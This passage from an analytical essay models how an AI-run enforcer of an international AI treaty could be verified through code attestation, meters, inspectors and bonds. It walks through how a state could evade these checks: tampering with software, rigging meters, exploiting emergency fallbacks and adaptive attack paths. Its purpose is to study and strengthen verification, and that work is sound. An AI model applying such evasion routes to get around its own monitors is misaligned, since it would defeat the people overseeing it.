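This model is too pessimistic if one safeguard can stand in for another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one of the six could verify compliance without the others. If the meters failed and an engineer reported the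 breach, the enforcer could still take A's bond, provided the treaty let it accept such evidence.

The model overstates the benefit of the check if A reacts to it. The table keeps the inputs at 0.90 in both columns, but a state that can no longer alter the software has more reason to tamper with the meters. If that lowered the inputs to 0.70, the total would be about 0.50, and the check would add less than five percentage points.

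### If a cheat takes the cheapest route

The second model is based on what it would cost A to get away with a breach. Suppose tampering with the software costs 1 and every other route, such as rigging the meters or bribing the bank, costs 5. A takes the cheapest route, so a breach costs it 1. If attestation raises the cost of tampering to 100, A switches to one of the other routes and pays 5.

That is still a fivefold increase, enough to deter A from a breach worth 3 but not from one worth 10. But most of the effort is wasted, because raising the cost of tampering from 5 to 100 doesn't change what A pays. If B could raise the cost of any route by one unit for each unit it spent, the 99 units it put into the software could have raised the cost of each of the five routes to 24.

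Computer security researchers often make a similar assumption. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020), the attacker takes whichever path to a target is most likely to succeed, so the defender tries to make the attacker's best path as unlikely to succeed as possible.

A real attacker can try more than one path. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) points out that attackers see which attempts fail and can switch to something else, though repeated failures may get them locked out. Suppose A has four routes left after the software check, each with an independent 20% chance of success. If A can try all four without anyone noticing the failures, its chance of success is 59%. If each failure has a 50% chance of exposing A and ending its attempts, the chance falls to about 32%. So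 B can gain a lot by getting better at noticing failed attempts, even if it can't make any single route harder.

The model also assumes that B has correctly identified the routes. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that fraud in online and phone purchases rose only gradually in the decade after American banks moved to chip cards in 2015. One might have expected criminals to shift to these purchases quickly, as they did in many other countries, because the new cards were much harder to copy.

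One likely reason is that criminals didn't need to move. The cards still had magnetic stripes, and fraudsters could keep copying those and using the copies in shops, according to the Kansas City Fed's briefing (2025). Later data are mixed. Hayashi (2026) reports in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that between 2021 and 2023, fraud with the card present rose on one type of debit network and fell on the other, while fraud without the card kept rising on both.

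A treaty could easily include a fallback like the magnetic stripe on a chip card. Chips break, so the drafters might let the bank accept an order without a signed report while engineers repair the hardware. A could then damage the hardware and send a forged order through the emergency procedure. Tampering would still cost about 1, however good the attestation was.

### If the agreement has to last

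The third model adds time. Suppose the enforcer works today but has a 1% chance each year of failing for good. The chance that it is still working after t years is 0.99ᵗ, which is about 82% after 20 years and 37% after 100.

If software tampering accounts for 0.3 percentage points of that 1% yearly risk, a perfect check lowers the risk to 0.7%. The enforcer's chance of lasting 20 years rises to 87%, and of lasting a century to about 50%. A 90% chance of lasting a century would require a yearly risk from all causes of about 0.1%, which no software check can achieve while the other risks total 0.7%.

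The weakest assumption here is that the risk stays the same. A fixed limit on training becomes less useful as methods improve, so the risk may well grow. If it started at 1% and grew by 2% a year (from 1% to 1.02%, and so on), the chance of lasting a century would be about 4%.

But uncertainty about the yearly risk can raise the enforcer's long-run chance of survival. Suppose B thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting a century is 53%, because there is a one-in-two chance that the enforcer is the reliable kind, which would probably survive. Each year without a failure would also be evidence that B got the reliable kind.

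The model also treats every failure as permanent and equally bad. The two states could repair some failures, and a treaty that collapsed in its ninetieth year would still have done most of what its makers wanted.

### The case for checking the software

Despite these limits, the software check is probably one of the first safeguards B should want. If A can replace the program, good meters and an honest bank are useless, because the doctored program can ignore the meters and never send the bank an order. Without a check, replacing the program may also be the easiest way for A to break its commitment, since a few engineers could do it and restore the original before an inspector arrived.

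Other kinds of cheating tend to involve more people. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices a scheme has and how loyal they are. If each accomplice has a 2% chance of reporting the scheme, one with three accomplices will be reported about 6% of the time, and one with a hundred about 87% of the time. Forcing A to replace a small scheme with a large one is therefore valuable even if the large one costs A no more money.

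A failed check can also be useful evidence. If A refuses to let its machine answer B's challenges, B still hasn't seen a forbidden training run. But Baker and colleagues point out that states can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and can make refusal itself a breach of the treaty.

Code also lets A and B check the same thing and get the same answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that all parties can inspect a piece of code "down to the byte", whereas nobody can get a comparable guarantee about a human inspector. An inspector who walks through a data centre sees and remembers things that have nothing to do with the treaty, but programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires.

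Code verification can therefore strengthen more than one link in the chain. A might refuse to let B's inspectors read its training records but agree to run a jointly approved program on them and send B only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated the basic method, in which organisations jointly inspect a program and then run it on private data from more than one of them. If such programs raised B's confidence in the inputs from 0.90 to 0.95, the total in the first model would rise from 0.65 to 0.68.

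Harack thinks that current confidential computing, the commercial form of trusted hardware, could support initial verification of ordinary commercial AI, but that relying on it might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break it. To address this, he proposes that A's machines produce cryptographic commitments, short values that fix what the data was without revealing it, as they work. A would later bring the data to a secure data centre that both states oversee, where equipment would compare it with the commitments and run the agreed tests in private.

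### Kernel and context

Verification also changes what B has to trust, which can be divided into a kernel and its context. The kernel is the mechanism that the parties can inspect and test. The context is everything else they have to believe before they can conclude from a passed test that someone is keeping a promise. In the treaty, the kernel includes the compilers, the hash and the chip that signs the reports. The context includes the accuracy of the meters, the bank's willingness to obey, and the assumption that 10²⁶ operations is still a sensible limit.

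The parties can take a kernel apart, attack it and repeat a test that went wrong. Their confidence in the context comes from experience with institutions, knowledge of the people involved and common sense, and will usually be lower than their confidence in the kernel.

Even a kernel has to be trusted to some extent. Mathematicians use programs called proof assistants to check proofs, and each relies on a small core, also called a kernel, to decide whether a proof is valid. Tristan Stérin used an AI model to look for bugs in these programs and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement. Lean, another proof assistant, guards against this by letting separately written checkers examine the same proof, much as A and B can each compile the enforcer with their own tools. But a checker can't establish that the formal statement it has approved is the theorem the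 mathematician had in mind. Similarly, as Baker and colleagues observe, verifying the size of a training run doesn't establish whether the limit deals with the danger.

Still, this is better than trusting a person. If the treaty relied on a human arbitrator, B would have to ask whether she would stay honest for 20 years under pressures that nobody can foresee. With an AI enforcer, B can ask whether A could open a particular chip without leaving a mark, or whether a particular bank has property within reach of A's courts. Different experts can work on these questions, and experiments can answer some of them.

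The designers can also move parts of the context into the kernel. For example, when B chooses one of ten meters at random and dismantles the other nine, it replaces a belief about A's honesty with something closer to a test. The meaning of the rules is much harder to move, because the most important test cases don't exist yet.

### When a doubtful deal is worth signing

A treaty with a 65% chance of holding may still be worth signing, depending on what would happen to B without it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* notes that if a deal is attractive enough, both sides can accept some chance that it will fail, especially if they have a fairly robust way to recover what they staked.

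The essay's example shows how large that chance can be. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the 5,000 units that the deal gives each state are worth about 3.7, and the even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 unit is worth 2.

Suppose B gets 1 unit whenever the deal fails, perhaps because A used the years of peace to prepare a decisive betrayal. Since 1 unit is worth nothing on this scale, signing is worth 3.7q to B, where q is the chance that the deal holds. B should sign if 3.7q > 2, so q must be above about 0.54.

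In the first model, q was 0.46 before the software check and 0.65 after it, so the check changes B's decision. With the other estimates unchanged, any confidence in the software above about 0.83 would be enough, so B doesn't need the full 0.99. That margin allows for some doubt about the hardware, though not much for a chip that A can take apart in private. If A responded to the check by rigging the meters, so that q fell to 0.50, B would be better off refusing even though the check had passed.

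The threshold depends heavily on what failure leaves behind:

- If failure merely restores the original gamble, signing is worth 3.7q + 2(1 − q). That is more than 2 whenever q is above zero, so any chance of success is enough.
- If failure leaves B with the 10 units it has today, B should sign when q is above about 0.37.
- If failure leaves B with 1 unit, the threshold is the 0.54 above.

B may therefore gain as much from limiting the damage of a failed treaty as from making failure less likely. For instance, it could keep its research teams together to re-enter the race if A broke the deal. A would want to do the same, and each side's preparations might look to the other like preparations to cheat.

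The threshold also depends on how a state rates its prospects without a deal. If A believed it had a 65% chance of winning the race and that a failed deal would leave it with 1 unit, it would sign only if q were above 0.70. The other parts of the chain cap q at 0.654, so A would not sign however reliable the software check was. A government that valued every unit equally would refuse even a certain deal, since the gamble gives it 5,000.5 units on average.

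### How a proof can make people careless

These calculations assume that B interprets the check correctly. Most people misread a much more familiar check, the padlock that web browsers have long shown beside a site's address. The padlock means only that outsiders can't read or alter what passes over the connection, so a fraudulent shop can have one too.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. Only 11% understood the padlock as a statement about the connection and nothing more. About half thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe.

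The survey also showed participants a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked whether they would continue with an order. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the same page with or without the padlock. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue, compared with 50% without it. Among those who saw the padlock, 89% of people who mentioned it when explaining their assessment said they would probably continue, compared with 63% of those who didn't mention it. People who mentioned the padlock but misunderstood it were also more likely to call the shop trustworthy than those who mentioned it and understood it.

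The shop was hypothetical and nobody spent any money. As von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge, people may also think harder about a padlock after a survey asks them about trust. Governments would have experts who knew exactly what an attestation report meant, but those experts don't set the budget. Inspectors cost money every year and annoy the state they inspect, and a finance minister who hears that the enforcer has passed every check for five years may see little reason to keep paying the inspectors.

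In the first model, such a saving could make the treaty less reliable than it was before anyone verified the code. With confidence in the software at 0.99, this happens once confidence in the inputs drops below about 0.64. If dismissing the inspectors lowered that confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, the treaty's overall reliability would be 0.43, compared with 0.46 before verification.

Dropping the inspectors would be especially unwise now. Baker and colleagues think states could set up the methods that rely on people with relatively little preparation, but expect that determined states could get around the chips and attached devices until much more research is done. Jin and colleagues, who warned against advertising their guardrail proofs as proof of safety, suggest that users should insist on guardrails that have done well in shared tests and survived deliberate attacks. For the treaty, that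 would mean reporting the results of such attacks with every passed check, so that ministers could see both how often the enforcer had made mistakes and how often its hash had matched.

A verified enforcer may also get more power than it should. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any penalty. That could let someone stop a mistaken order, but it would also let A's friends block a correct one. People will be most tempted to leave out the approvals when code verification has never failed.

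### Threats and bargains

How much credibility code verification adds also depends on the kind of commitment. Leskelä noted that simple automatic devices suit threats better than complicated trades. A device that destroys something when a sensor trips needs only one condition and one action, but an agreement to share resources for decades might need thousands of rulings, many about things that don't exist when the parties sign.

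A threat can also work when people doubt it. If punishment would reduce A's payoff by 1,000 and a breach would raise it by only 50, even a 10% chance of punishment is enough to deter A, provided A cares about the average outcome. The resource-sharing deal above needed better than even odds.

Code verification adds relatively little to the simplest threats, because everyone can already see how the device that enforces them works, and the threat may be effective even if the device is unreliable. Verification is more useful for a complicated bargain that needs an AI model to interpret it. But complicated bargains also depend most on context, so verifying the code settles a smaller share of what the parties need to know.

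Leskelä expected cooperative commitments to be much easier to make credible than extortion. Apart from the simplest devices, most ways of proving a commitment take work from both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to do its share. In her example, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages unless he gets what he wants. The kidnapper could still bind himself privately, but she considered that unwise because a commitment does little to persuade a victim who never verifies it.

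Suppose A builds an AI system that will attack B's data centres unless B pays, and offers to prove that the system is genuine. B can partly protect itself by declining to send a challenge or examine the code. But A could publish the code and replace B's nonce with an unpredictable public number, such as tomorrow's lottery result. B's allies and newspapers could then check the report even if B didn't want them to. They would still have to understand what the system would do, which could take months of testing for a complicated AI model, and B could refuse to help.

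The treaty's enforcer also makes a threat, since it says it will take a state's bond. But A and B each want the other to believe that threat, so both have a reason to compile the source, exchange challenges and let the other side examine their machines.
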